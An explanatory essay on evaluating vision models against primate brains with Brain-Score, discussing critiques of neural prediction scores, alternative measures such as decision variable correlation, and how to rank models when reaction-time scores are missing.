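Predictions from another person's brain covered 0.96 of the leading dimension on average, and 0.87 of the top ten together. Nakamura and colleagues then compared trained networks with untrained ones of the same architecture. In 29 cases, the two networks predicted brain activity almost equally well, with correlations within 0.01 of each other. In 23 of these, the gap in coverage was larger than for 90% of pairs of human brains with similarly close accuracy. The trained network had better coverage in 21 of them.

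It is worrying that prediction accuracy can fail to distinguish a trained network from one with random weights. But that difference is easy for a new test to detect, and the study does not show that coverage would separate the leading models on Brain-Score. The recordings came from V1 to V4, so they do not show whether the method works in IT. Nakamura and colleagues also caution that good coverage of one region's activity does not make a whole model brain-like.

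### None of these tests requires a decision in time

The time dimension is optional in the NeuroAI Turing Test, so a model can pass on responses averaged over time. *Only Brains Align with Brains* averages each model's activations over the whole three-second video, and Nakamura and colleagues use one response pattern per photograph. A model could do well on all three tests without any way to stop processing and respond. The NeuroAI Turing Test allows reaction times as the behavioural measure but does not require them.

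The steered transformer suggests that neural scores and reaction times may be only loosely connected. Its two extreme versions differed by 0.10 in IT score, more than the whole spread across seven architectures, but had nearly the same outputs. If a researcher attached the same accumulator to the outputs of both, as Cheng and colleagues did with VGG-19, the two versions should produce nearly the same reaction times and fit human times about equally well. If the researcher read answers from intermediate layers instead, the times could differ, because steering changes the activity there.

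Scoring early and late IT activity separately might also help resolve the confusion between ResNet18 and CORnet-S, because only CORnet-S's activity changes while an image stays the same.

Reaction times could also produce ties. Cheng and colleagues found that CORnet-S and VGG-19 fit human reaction times almost equally well. To test whether such a small difference is meaningful, researchers could use model recovery again. They would generate artificial reaction times from each model, with as much variation as people show, fit every model to them, and count how often the model that generated the times predicts them best.

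## Does predicting neurons mean seeing as people do?

People who cite a model's high IT score usually want to claim that the model sees roughly as people do, not just that it predicts a monkey's neurons. Schrimpf and colleagues gave the reasoning in their 2018 preprint, arguing that the networks that function most like the brain will contain the mechanisms most like the brain's.

This inference can fail even when there is no statistical doubt about a model's lead. Monkeys may not see as people do. The regression may rely on something in the pictures that has little to do with recognising objects. A network may also contain the same features as IT but not use them to name objects. *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a digital clock, which predicts the time on a mechanical clock perfectly but works completely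 differently.

### From monkeys to people

At the time of Bowers and colleagues' paper, Brain-Score's IT score rested on five studies of three macaques in total, which had seen two very similar sets of pictures. Using the score to claim that a model sees as people do requires evidence that these monkeys can stand in for people.

There is good evidence that monkeys resemble people in identifying objects at a glance, since Rajalingham et al. found that monkeys matched the human pattern of difficulty almost as well as other people did. But those monkeys were performing the task, while the monkeys in MajajHong2015 only looked at the images. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, point out that the objects in these experiments, such as cars and planes, may not matter to monkeys as they do to people.

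Similar choices don't guarantee similar neurons, so recordings from people are better evidence. Networks can predict activity in human IT. According to *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict*, trained networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variance there than untrained ones, and fitting the networks' features to the brain data improved the match by a further 124%. Training apparently gives a network many of the right features but in the wrong proportions. A regression corrects those proportions, so the neural score doesn't measure how wrong they were.

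The match can also be much weaker. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021) scanned people with a more powerful fMRI design and used RSA to compare the scans with many networks. According to Bowers and colleagues, early layers resembled V1, but later layers did not resemble later visual areas, even for familiar objects. For unfamiliar objects, no layer matched well. The networks included CORnet-S, which had ranked first on Brain-Score in 2019.

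Species may not be the main reason for this failure, because models that score well on one set of monkey recordings don't always score well on another. At the time, Brain-Score had two V1 benchmarks, and models' scores on the two had a correlation of only 0.42. A version of the small network MobileNet ranked in the top ten on one, with a score of 0.783, but outside the top 110 on the other, with 0.245. Changing the pictures and the recording method may affect scores as much as changing the species.

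### What in the pictures drives the prediction

Every object in MajajHong2015 appears on an unrelated background, so a network can't identify a car by the road beneath it. But a regression can still use the background to predict the neurons' responses. Malhotra and Bowers (2024) tested how much it relies on the background in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*.

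They used the full set of 3,200 pictures, 640 more than the benchmark uses. Some of these show the same object in one standard pose on different backgrounds. They fitted Brain-Score's regression to all the pictures in other poses and half of those in the standard pose, which left 168 pairs for testing. In the control condition, the network was given the same picture the monkey saw. In the swap condition, it was given a picture of the same object from the same viewpoint on a different background. If the predictions depended on the object, the swap should have made little difference. Across four networks, the swap reduced the explained variance by more than half.

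Malhotra and Bowers conclude that much of the score comes from features that aren't part of the object. This seems right, but it doesn't show that the networks differ from IT, because IT neurons may respond to backgrounds too. Suppose the object accounts for 70% of the variance in a neuron's response and the background for the other 30%. A perfect model of that neuron would explain all the variance in the control condition. In the swap condition, its prediction and the recording would share only the part due to the object. The correlation would then be 0.70 and the variance explained 0.70² = 49%, so a perfect model would also lose more than half its score.

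The experiment therefore shows that the score doesn't measure only object recognition, but it can't show whether networks use the background more than monkeys do. Researchers could test this by using a monkey's response to one picture in each pair to predict its response to the other. If that prediction were much more accurate than the networks' predictions, the networks would be relying too much on backgrounds. Both pictures come from the same dataset, so the recordings should already exist.

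Other recordings suggest that networks do rely on backgrounds too much. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023), used data from two monkeys that saw 14 photographs each. The experimenters repeatedly shifted each photograph relative to the monkey's gaze to map how strongly the neurons responded to every part of it. The neurons responded to faces, to other objects and to things that usually accompany a face. In highly accurate networks, the units that best fitted these neurons responded strongly to the background instead. The evidence is narrow because it comes from few photographs and from neurons in parts of IT chosen for their response to faces. But unlike the swap experiment, it compares the network's use of the background with the monkey's.

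A network can even match IT while using a cue that no monkey would use. Bowers and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers added a small patch of pixels to each photograph, with its position indicating the category. Networks trained on these photographs learned to use the patch and ignore the object. When the researchers placed the patches in similar positions for categories that evoke similar responses in IT, a network's RSA score with macaque IT came close to that of a network trained on ordinary photographs. The researchers had built IT's geometry into the patches, so the result shows that such a match is possible but not that it is common. When they used regression instead of RSA, the position of the patches didn't matter, but the networks predicted IT much better when the patches were present than when they were absent.

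In ordinary photographs, the most likely cue of this kind is texture. A cat's shape and fur appear together, so a network that responds to fur can predict neurons that respond to shape. To separate the two, researchers made pictures of cat shapes with the texture of elephant skin. People call them cats, while many networks trained on ImageNet classify them by texture. A high IT score doesn't show which cue a network uses. However, Wichmann et al. (2023) note that some newer networks rely on shape about as much as people do.

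The number of features may matter as well as their kind. Bowers and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Elmoznino and Bonner, who counted how many principal components it took to capture most of the variation in a network layer's activity. Layers that needed more components predicted both macaque IT and human visual cortex better, even after the researchers accounted for layer size, depth and training. A regression with more independent signals to combine is more likely to find a mixture that fits. So one network could outscore another because its activity is more varied, even if it doesn't process images more like the brain does.

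### Brain-Score and the perception of texture

A neural score that measures likeness to human vision in general should also predict how well a network handles visual tasks other than naming objects. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* tests this with texture, using 12 networks trained on ImageNet. The images were 5,640 photographs of textures that people had sorted into 47 classes, such as striped, blotchy and woven.

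The researchers described each photograph by which of a network's features tend to be active in the same places:

Gᵢⱼ = Σₘ FᵢₘFⱼₘ

Here Fᵢₘ is the activity of feature i at position m. If one feature responds to vertical edges and another to dark patches, G is large for that pair when edges and patches occur together across the image. The sum discards where they occur, which suits textures because a striped pattern still looks striped wherever the stripes start.

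A computer then grouped photographs with similar tables into 47 clusters, and the researchers measured how much information a photograph's cluster gave about its human label. Perfect agreement would give log₂ 47, or about 5.5 bits. The best network reached about 2.7 bits, equivalent to narrowing 47 possible labels down to about seven.

Texture quality had no statistically significant correlation with Brain-Score. The correlation was −0.10 for the IT score, −0.17 for the overall neural score and −0.03 for the behavioural score.

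This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because it comes from only 12 networks. With a correlation of −0.10, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.50, so a fairly strong positive relationship is still possible. The 12 also include five versions of ResNet and three of DenseNet, which makes the effective sample even smaller. The study does rule out a very close link among networks of this type. Someone who needs a model of texture perception should therefore test for it directly rather than choose the network with the highest IT score.

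### Do better classifiers predict neurons worse?

By 2018, gains in accuracy on ImageNet had stopped making the best networks more brain-like. Five years later, Linsley and colleagues compared ImageNet accuracy with IT prediction for 104 networks on three of Brain-Score's datasets and found that the more accurate recent networks predicted IT less well.

They found the same trade-off with 135 networks on the recordings that map responses across a photograph. It held for transformers, networks trained without labels, networks trained on more data than ImageNet, and networks trained to resist tiny image changes designed to cause errors. For instance, a small ConvNeXt with 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet predicted the neurons' responses as well as a large ResNet with 84.9%.

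There are two obvious explanations. Newer networks may have less brain-like architectures, or their training may teach them to use the wrong features. To separate these, Linsley and colleagues kept the architectures and changed the training. They used maps of which parts of a photograph matter to people, collected through a game called ClickMe. A network has a similar map, which shows how much a change at each point in the image would affect its answer. A method called the neural harmonizer penalises differences between the two:

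loss = classification error + λ × (difference between the network's map and the human map)

The number λ sets how much the human map counts. The researchers trained six networks this way, using human maps for 200,000 images. On average, these networks predicted all three groups of neurons significantly better than the best ordinary network did. Training therefore seems to be a larger part of the problem than architecture. The result also gives some support for using monkeys, since data from people probably wouldn't improve predictions of monkey neurons unless the two species relied on many of the same parts of an image.

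Linsley, Feng and Serre's argument in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) covers perception as well as neurons. Across three benchmarks, they found that networks' similarity to primates was levelling off, and in some cases getting worse, as accuracy reached or passed the human level. They suggest that the networks may have adopted visual strategies that primates don't use, and want vision scientists to build models based on biology instead of waiting for better AI to provide them.

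In scaling experiments from Schrimpf's group at EPFL, models' behaviour kept getting more human-like as model size and training data grew, while their neural scores levelled off.

The two groups largely agree about neurons, since neither finds that predictions keep improving as networks become more capable. They differ on whether the score stays flat or falls, but one compares networks by accuracy and the other by size and amount of training data. Two networks of the same size can differ in accuracy because their developers trained them differently. If some training methods raise accuracy by teaching features that IT doesn't use, the neural score would fall as accuracy rose, even if it stayed flat as networks grew.

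The conflict over behaviour is harder to resolve, because one group finds continued improvement and the other a plateau or decline. The two groups may be counting different things as human-like. A network could agree with people more often about what is in a photograph while relying on quite different parts of it, so its choices would become more human-like without any improvement in its match to ClickMe maps. Researchers could check this by scoring the same networks on both measures, at several sizes and with several training methods.

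### Comparing decisions instead of responses

A regression can use any combination of a network's features to predict a neuron's response, whether or not the network would use those features to recognise an object. Qian and colleagues instead compare how a network and a brain would each sort the same images, using a measure they call decision variable correlation (DVC).

In the task of telling cars from planes, for example, the researchers use principal components analysis to reduce the activity of each observer, whether a brain or a network, to 25 numbers per image. They then find the direction that best separates the two categories. An image's position along that direction is its decision variable. A typical car lies far on the car side, and a car that looks rather like a plane lies near the boundary.

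Next, they correlate the two observers' decision variables across the cars alone, then across the planes alone. If they combined the categories, any two observers who could tell cars from planes would get a high correlation. Among the cars, the correlation is high only if the same cars look more plane-like to both observers. Eight categories make 28 pairs, each with two correlations, and DVC is the average of all 56.

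Noise lowers the correlation, so the researchers split each observer's neurons or units into two halves and calculate

DVC = r(between observers) / √[r(A₁, A₂) × r(B₁, B₂)]

The numerator is the geometric mean of the four correlations between a half of observer A and a half of observer B. The denominator is the geometric mean of two correlations, one between the halves of A and one between the halves of B. If the numerator is 0.30 and the halves correlate at 0.60 for A and 0.80 for B, the DVC is 0.30 / √(0.60 × 0.80) = 0.43.

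Qian and colleagues applied this to the recordings behind MajajHong2015, combining V4 and IT:

| Comparison | Average DVC |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| 43 networks trained on ImageNet, with monkeys | 0.29 |
| 9 networks trained to resist deliberate tampering, with monkeys | 0.27 |
| 13 networks trained on larger datasets, with monkeys | 0.24 |

Among the 43 ImageNet networks, DVC fell as accuracy rose (correlation −0.70). This agrees with Linsley and colleagues' result, although the method is quite different. The networks trained to resist tampering became much more like each other (0.69) but no more like the monkeys.

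The gap between 0.57 and 0.29 is large, but the 0.57 comes from a single pair of monkeys. In IT alone, the two monkeys agreed at only 0.41. Qian and colleagues also used the second-to-last layer of every network, whereas Brain-Score chooses whichever layer fits best. If the most IT-like layer is further from the output in more accurate networks, always using the second-to-last layer could explain part of the decline. Repeating the analysis for every layer would show how much it explains.

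Their results seem to contradict work on error consistency, in which networks trained on larger datasets matched people better. This is partly because error consistency depends on accuracy, and those networks were closer to human accuracy on distorted images. Earlier studies had also converted each network's output into 16 everyday categories by combining the probabilities of related ImageNet labels. Qian and colleagues found that this biased networks towards some categories, and that shared biases made the networks look more alike than they were. When the researchers trained a new classifier for the 16 categories instead, most of the discrepancy disappeared. DVC ignores such biases, so it is a cleaner measure of how observers represent images but a less complete measure of behaviour, since people have biases too.

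### Controlled experiments or benchmarks?

Bowers and colleagues think better scores of this kind would not solve the underlying problem. In a controlled experiment, a researcher changes one thing, such as whether a picture is a photograph or a line drawing, and sees what difference it makes. Brain-Score's datasets contain changes like this. Majaj and colleagues varied the size, position and pose of objects, and model-vs-human includes photographs and sketches. But the score averages over all of them, so it doesn't show whether a change affects the model in the same way as it affects the brain or the person.

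They want models to face what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls severe tests, which are experiments that would very probably expose a model as wrong if, and only if, it were wrong in some way that matters. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) explains that the idea applies to neural networks because their millions of parameters are largely impossible to interpret, so good performance alone reveals little about how they work. Severe tests can also guide improvement. If a network calls the cat with elephant skin an elephant, its makers know that they need to work on shape, which they couldn't learn from an IT score of 0.45.

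Bowers and colleagues also object that Brain-Score excludes rival theories by accepting only models that take images as input. Irving Biederman's theory of recognition by components, for example, holds that people recognise an object from simple parts and how they fit together. A later neural network, JIM, implements the theory but works on simple line drawings. It accounts for several findings about human vision that current networks don't, yet would get no useful score on Brain-Score.

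The Brain-Score community answered in the same journal issue. In *Let's move forward*, DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023) argue that vision starts from images, so a scientific model of vision must too. They say that theories built on specially made stimuli cover almost none of the images a person could see, and that separate explanations for separate effects will never add up to a model of vision. They don't regard current networks as perfect, but they complain that the critics offer no better model, and think it fair to call networks the best available until someone produces a better one. Schrimpf et al. (2020) share this outlook, describing progress as a cycle of building models, testing them against all the experimental results and discarding the less accurate ones.

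DiCarlo and colleagues see no conflict between experiments and benchmarks, since any pattern of human behaviour should be convertible into a benchmark. They had begun with six of the papers that the critics cited:

| Papers | Status in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Baker and Elder (2022), on how the parts of a shape fit together | Now a benchmark, and some networks fall within the human noise ceiling |
| Two papers that tested only networks | No human data to compare with, so someone would have to collect them |
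| Three papers with human results such as reaction times | No standard way for networks to produce comparable results |

The critics replied that none of this addressed their main objection, that a good prediction may come from the wrong features. They denied wanting to abandon neural networks and said they were building their own public set of controlled tests, MindSet. They were also surprised by the result for Baker and Elder, who had reported that networks, including a version of CORnet, failed to use the arrangement of parts as people do.

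Both results could be correct. DiCarlo and colleagues may have tested newer networks, or the benchmark may measure something other than the effect that Baker and Elder reported. Suppose people recognise 90% of normal shapes and 60% of shapes with rearranged parts, while a network recognises 75% of each. Both average 75%, so a benchmark that compared only the averages would give the network a perfect score. But rearranging the parts lowers people's accuracy by 30 percentage points and doesn't affect the network's, and the experiment was designed to measure that difference. The critics therefore welcomed the new benchmark on condition that it scores the effect of the change.

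This seems a reasonable condition, and it fits Brain-Score's definition of a benchmark, which includes both a dataset and a way of comparing results. A benchmark could score the 30-point drop directly. Another could use the background experiment and score how closely a network's loss after the swap matches the monkey's.

The argument over the "best" model is harder to settle, because each side wants something different from a model. Networks are clearly the best at predicting responses to arbitrary photographs, for which JIM makes no predictions. But a model limited to line drawings may be more useful for explaining particular effects, such as people's sensitivity to how parts fit together. Wichmann et al. expect networks to catch up on many of these effects, as they have with distorted images, and point out that the critics give no evidence that the remaining failures are permanent.

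Only one of the six papers, Baker and Elder's, had become a benchmark by the time of the exchange. DiCarlo and colleagues called reaction times a goal for future models and for Brain-Score. They cited Spoerer and colleagues as evidence that networks can produce reaction times, but the platform still has no task that returns them.

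## Ranking models when only some produce reaction times

If Brain-Score added a benchmark for reaction times, most of its models would have no score on it, and someone would have to decide how to count the missing scores. That choice can determine which model ranks first. Testers should therefore first state the claim they want to test, then list the outputs it requires, and decide how to treat a missing output before they see any results.

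### Start from the claim

People who call a vision model human-like may be making any of three claims:

| Claim | Outputs it requires | If a model has no reaction times |
|---|---|---|
| It is a good tool for predicting neurons | Predicted responses to new images | Leave reaction times out for every model |
| It models which objects people choose | A choice or a set of probabilities for each image | Leave reaction times out for every model |
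| It models how people make decisions | Choices and times, with variation between trials and a speed-accuracy trade-off | The model as released can't support the claim |

*Only Brains Align with Brains* similarly distinguishes tools for predicting brain activity from computational models of the visual cortex. The usual alignment scores may be enough to choose a tool, but claiming that a model computes the way the visual cortex does requires stronger evidence.

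Brain-Score requires a model to be able to attempt the same tasks as the experimental subjects. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude most current models from a reaction-time experiment. Schrimpf and colleagues recognized this difficulty in 2020, when they noted that if many kinds of benchmark are accepted, models must implement all of them.

### An invented example

Here are two invented models, with scores on a scale where 1 is the noise ceiling:

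| | Neural | Choice | Reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.70 | None |
| Model B | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Three simple ways of handling the gap give these averages:

| Treatment | A | B | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the scores each model has | 0.65 | 0.55 | A |
| Count the missing score as zero | 0.43 | 0.55 | B |
| Use only the measures both models have | 0.65 | 0.575 | A |

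Anyone who has seen the scores can pick the treatment that favours their own model, which is why the decision should come first.

Most of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what the ranking is meant to show. For predicting neurons, only the first column matters, and A leads by 0.60 to 0.55. For object choice, A leads by 0.70 to 0.60. For human decisions, only B has a score, so what matters is whether 0.50 is good enough. How to treat the missing score matters mainly to someone who wants a single overall number.

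### Averaging the scores a model has

This treatment uses all the data without making up missing scores. It works well if the gaps are accidental and the tests are about equally hard. But leaving out a test on which a model would do badly raises its average. If B's developers withheld its reaction-time score, B's average would rise from 0.55 to 0.575.

Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated the problem of missing scores with invented systems whose true abilities were known. Simple averages ranked the systems correctly when every system took every test. In one simulation, eight security products faced six kinds of attack, with a third of the combinations missing. A product tested mainly against the hardest attacks fell from second place to fifth, and the rank correlation between the averages and the true order dropped to 0.81.

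Something similar seems to have happened in the Algonauts Project 2023, a contest to predict brain activity. In a forum post, *Optimizing the score by choosing which voxels will be taken into account*, a participant describes submitting the same model's predictions twice. The second submission mistakenly predicted zero for up to a quarter of the voxels (the small volumes of brain that a scanner measures), and the score rose from 54.2 to 57.3. The participant suspected that the scoring program dropped undefined correlations before averaging. Any prediction that never varies has an undefined correlation, including a feedforward model's constant reaction times, so a reaction-time benchmark that dropped these correlations would reward models for not producing varying reaction times.

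### Counting a missing score as zero

Giving a zero to models that produce no reaction times removes the incentive to withhold a result. It also suits the claim about decisions, since a model with no way to determine when to respond fails part of the task. Kubilius and colleagues used this convention for object solution times, and it helped CORnet-S rank first in 2019.

A zero on Brain-Score can mean that a model wasn't run on a benchmark, that it is a feedforward model with no solution times, or that it actually scored zero. When Ahlert and colleagues examined Brain-Score in 2024, they treated scores of exactly zero as missing results. By that count, only 88 of the 241 models had results on every benchmark that counted towards the ranking. Most models fell into groups with 50, 33, 30 or 5 non-zero scores, presumably because some developers hadn't rerun their models when new benchmarks were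 added. A results table should mark "not run" and "cannot run" separately from a score of zero.

Scores can fall below zero if the benchmark uses a correlation. A model that is slow on the images people respond to quickly would then get a negative score and rank below a model given zero because it produces no reaction times.

The size of the penalty depends on how much weight reaction time gets. In the example, reaction time makes up a third of the total, so a zero on it determines which model ranks first. If reaction time were one of ten equally weighted behavioural benchmarks on Brain-Score, where behaviour makes up half the total, a reaction-time score of 0.50 would add only 0.025 to a model's overall score, and most developers could safely ignore it.

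### Comparing only what the models share

Scoring models only on the measures they share judges them all on the same basis, and it is the right approach when the claim doesn't involve reaction times. If the claim does involve them, this approach discards the only result that distinguishes model B.

Comparing models only on the tests they share can produce contradictory results. If P beats Q on one test, Q beats R on another, and R beats P on a third, no ranking can agree with all three results. Some models share no tests at all. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) describes a store of results, Every Eval Ever, that covers 165 AI models and 36 benchmarks. Only 15% of the possible model-benchmark combinations have a result, and 59% of pairs of models have no benchmark in common. Brain-Score can fill such gaps more easily because the platform can run existing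 models on new benchmarks itself.

A stricter version ranks only the models that have completed every task. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for search systems, does this for whichever tasks users select. They can leave out long documents, for instance, if a model trained on short ones would score low enough to distort the ranking. Subramanian and colleagues also left standard networks out of their beep experiment because those networks give only one answer per image.

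For Brain-Score, this approach would mean two tables, one with neural and choice scores for every model and another for the models that also produce reaction times. The second table would be short at first, but that seems better than a long table in which most of the reaction-time scores are placeholders.

### Filling the gap with an estimate

Statistical methods can estimate a missing score from the results that exist. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible total. Their formula is

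score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α controls how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. With α = 1, a model with a capability of 1 should score 73% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 0, and 27% on one with a difficulty of 2. A low score on a hard test therefore needn't count against a model. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, which gave them more overlap to work with.

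In Kang's simulations, a similar method recovered the true order almost perfectly, but the simulations favored the method because Kang generated the artificial results with the same kind of formula. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the mathematics platform MathArena, reports a test on real results. It hid 258 known scores and predicted them from each model's other results. The predictions were off by 5.53 percentage points on average, more than the gap between A and B on neural data.

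Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, estimate ranks instead of scores. For each test, they consider every complete order that agrees with the known results. If B ranks first of nine models tested on reaction times and A is untested, A could take any of ten positions. Only one is above B, so A has a one-in-ten chance of beating B. If A and B are the only models, the chance is one half, and A's wins on neural data and choice bring its total to 2.5 points, against 0.5 for B.

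They also calculate how far to trust such a result. If two models have met on z tests, the margin of error on the share of wins is

c = √[−ln(δ) / (2z)]

where δ is the accepted risk of error. With δ = 0.05 and the two tests that A and B share, c is 0.87, so even two wins out of two can't rule out that the models are equal. A would need to win six out of six.

These methods suit tests that nobody has run yet, but A has no reaction times until someone adds a stopping rule, and its score will then depend on the rule. The estimates also assume that models good at one thing tend to be good at others. Ho and colleagues accept that a single number can't fully capture a model's capabilities, but it works fairly well for their data, explaining 71% of the variance on average for benchmarks with more than 25 scores. On Brain-Score, the average correlation between measures was only about 0.2, so neural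 and choice scores would predict a missing reaction-time score poorly.

Testers can check how much their choice of treatment matters. When people in the beep experiment failed to respond in time, Subramanian and colleagues filled in a random category, which pulls accuracy towards chance. They then repeated the analysis without those trials and got similar results. Testers should likewise recompute a ranking under a different treatment and report whether the order changes, as it does for A and B.

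### Giving every model the same decision stage

Instead of guessing A's reaction-time score, testers can attach a stopping rule to A and measure it. For a fair comparison, they should attach the same rule to B. If B keeps its score of 0.50, its three scores total 1.65. A already has 1.30, so it leads only if its reaction-time score exceeds 0.35. B may not keep its 0.50, since the new rule could suit it less well than its own. Whatever B scores, A leads unless its reaction-time score is at least 0.15 below B's.

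A Brain-Score benchmark for reaction times could come with a standard accumulator, like the one Cheng and colleagues attached to VGG-19. Benchmarks for object choice already add a decoder, and Schrimpf and colleagues hoped that people who submitted behavioural benchmarks would include software to let models attempt the task.

If A then scores 0.45, the credit may belong to its vision or to the accumulator. Testers can find out by attaching the same stage to a weak network and an untrained one. The invented scores below also include a second stage, a race between noisy totals:

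| Reaction-time score | With the accumulator | With the noisy race |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Model B | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Weak trained network | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Untrained network | 0.15 | 0.05 |

With the accumulator, the weak network scores nearly as well as A, so A's 0.45 is little evidence that its vision is especially human-like; almost any trained classifier would score about as well. With the race, A and B both score well above the weak network, which suggests that their vision matters more. But A beats B with one stage and loses with the other, so neither has better reaction times in general. A has the higher average over all three measures with either stage, at 0.58 to 0.52 with the accumulator and 0.56 to 0.54 with the race.

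The control is worth running because models can fail to beat it. For example, none of Spoerer and colleagues' feedforward networks clearly beat an untrained BLNet.

For the control to be fair, testers should fit the stage separately to each network, using the same human data, because a stage tuned to A would disadvantage the others. They should score every combination on images and people left out of the fitting. They should also check each network's accuracy on the test images, because the most demanding control is a weak network about as accurate as A.

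Evaluators of AI agents have the same difficulty. An agent combines a language model with a "scaffold", the software that manages its tools and steps, and a leaderboard's averages mix the effects of the two. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) uses statistical models to estimate the separate effects of the model, the scaffold and the difficulty of the task. This works best when the same models and scaffolds appear in several combinations, as in the table above. The paper notes that a ranking based on these estimates has a different use from one based on ordinary averages, which describe the combination someone would actually use. Similarly, a designer who only wants to predict how long drivers take to recognise a road sign can use A with its accumulator without working out how much each contributes, but a scientist who claims that A's vision explains the drivers' times has to separate the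 two.

### A profile or a single rank?

A profile reports each score separately, with its uncertainty, so readers can see what a model does by itself and what the testers added. Model A's profile might list a neural score of 0.60 ± 0.04 and a choice score of 0.70 ± 0.04. It would also note that A produces no reaction times as released, but scores 0.45 on reaction times with the standard accumulator, compared with 0.40 for a weak network with the same accumulator.

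If ± 0.04 is a 95% interval for each model's score and the errors are independent, the interval for the difference between two models is about ± 0.06. A's lead of 0.10 on choice is then clear, but its lead of 0.05 on neural data is not. The errors are probably not independent, because both models are tested on the same images, so testers should resample the images and recalculate the difference each time. Brain-Score already reports an error with each score; the trial run scored 0.076 on the public IT benchmark, with an error of 0.005. But an error calculated from one set of recordings can't be used to estimate how much the score would change with other monkeys.

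Profiles also show strengths that averages hide. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) makes this argument about TabArena, a leaderboard that compares 27 models on 51 datasets and displays five overall measures. The paper adds a measure of how irreplaceable each model is. In the invented example, B comes second on most measures, but it is the only model that produces reaction times without help.

The best argument for a single rank is that it makes people commit to a view of which benchmarks matter. With a hundred benchmarks, nearly every developer can find one on which their model comes first. A rank with published weights shows what the field thinks is important and encourages debate about it. Schrimpf and colleagues wanted that debate, and chose equal weights in 2020 only because any others seemed arbitrary. They also expected a ranking to attract engineers who would otherwise compete on machine-learning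 benchmarks, and to show modellers which changes were improvements. A contest with a prize also needs a single ranking to decide the winner.

They mentioned ranking models by their worst score instead of their average, which fits their preference for models that do well on everything. This would put B first, since its lowest score is 0.50 and A's is 0.45 with the accumulator. But the result would then depend entirely on one benchmark, perhaps the noisiest or the one with the least accurate ceiling.

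On balance, each model's profile of separate scores should come before any overall rank, because the measures on Brain-Score agree so little that an average hides most of the information in them. A single rank is still useful for a specific claim, if it compares only models that produce every output the claim requires. Some readers will look only at the rank, so the table should at least show which scores are missing and which models needed an added stage to produce reaction times.

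### A checklist for claims of human-likeness

1. **Claim.** Do the developers mean that the model predicts neurons, chooses as people do, or decides as people do?
2. **Outputs.** Does the released model produce everything that the claim requires? If someone added a decision stage, does the claim cover the combination or only the vision model?
3. **Scores.** Which benchmarks, metric and noise ceiling did the testers use, and on what date did they take the ranking?
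4. **Gaps.** How did the testers treat missing scores, did they decide beforehand, and does another treatment change the order?
5. **Fitting.** Did anyone use human reaction times to train the model or set its threshold? If so, how well does it do on new images and new people?
6. **Control.** How well does a weak or untrained network do with the same decision stage?
7. **Margin.** Is the lead larger than the uncertainty, including the uncertainty from testing other images and other animals or people?
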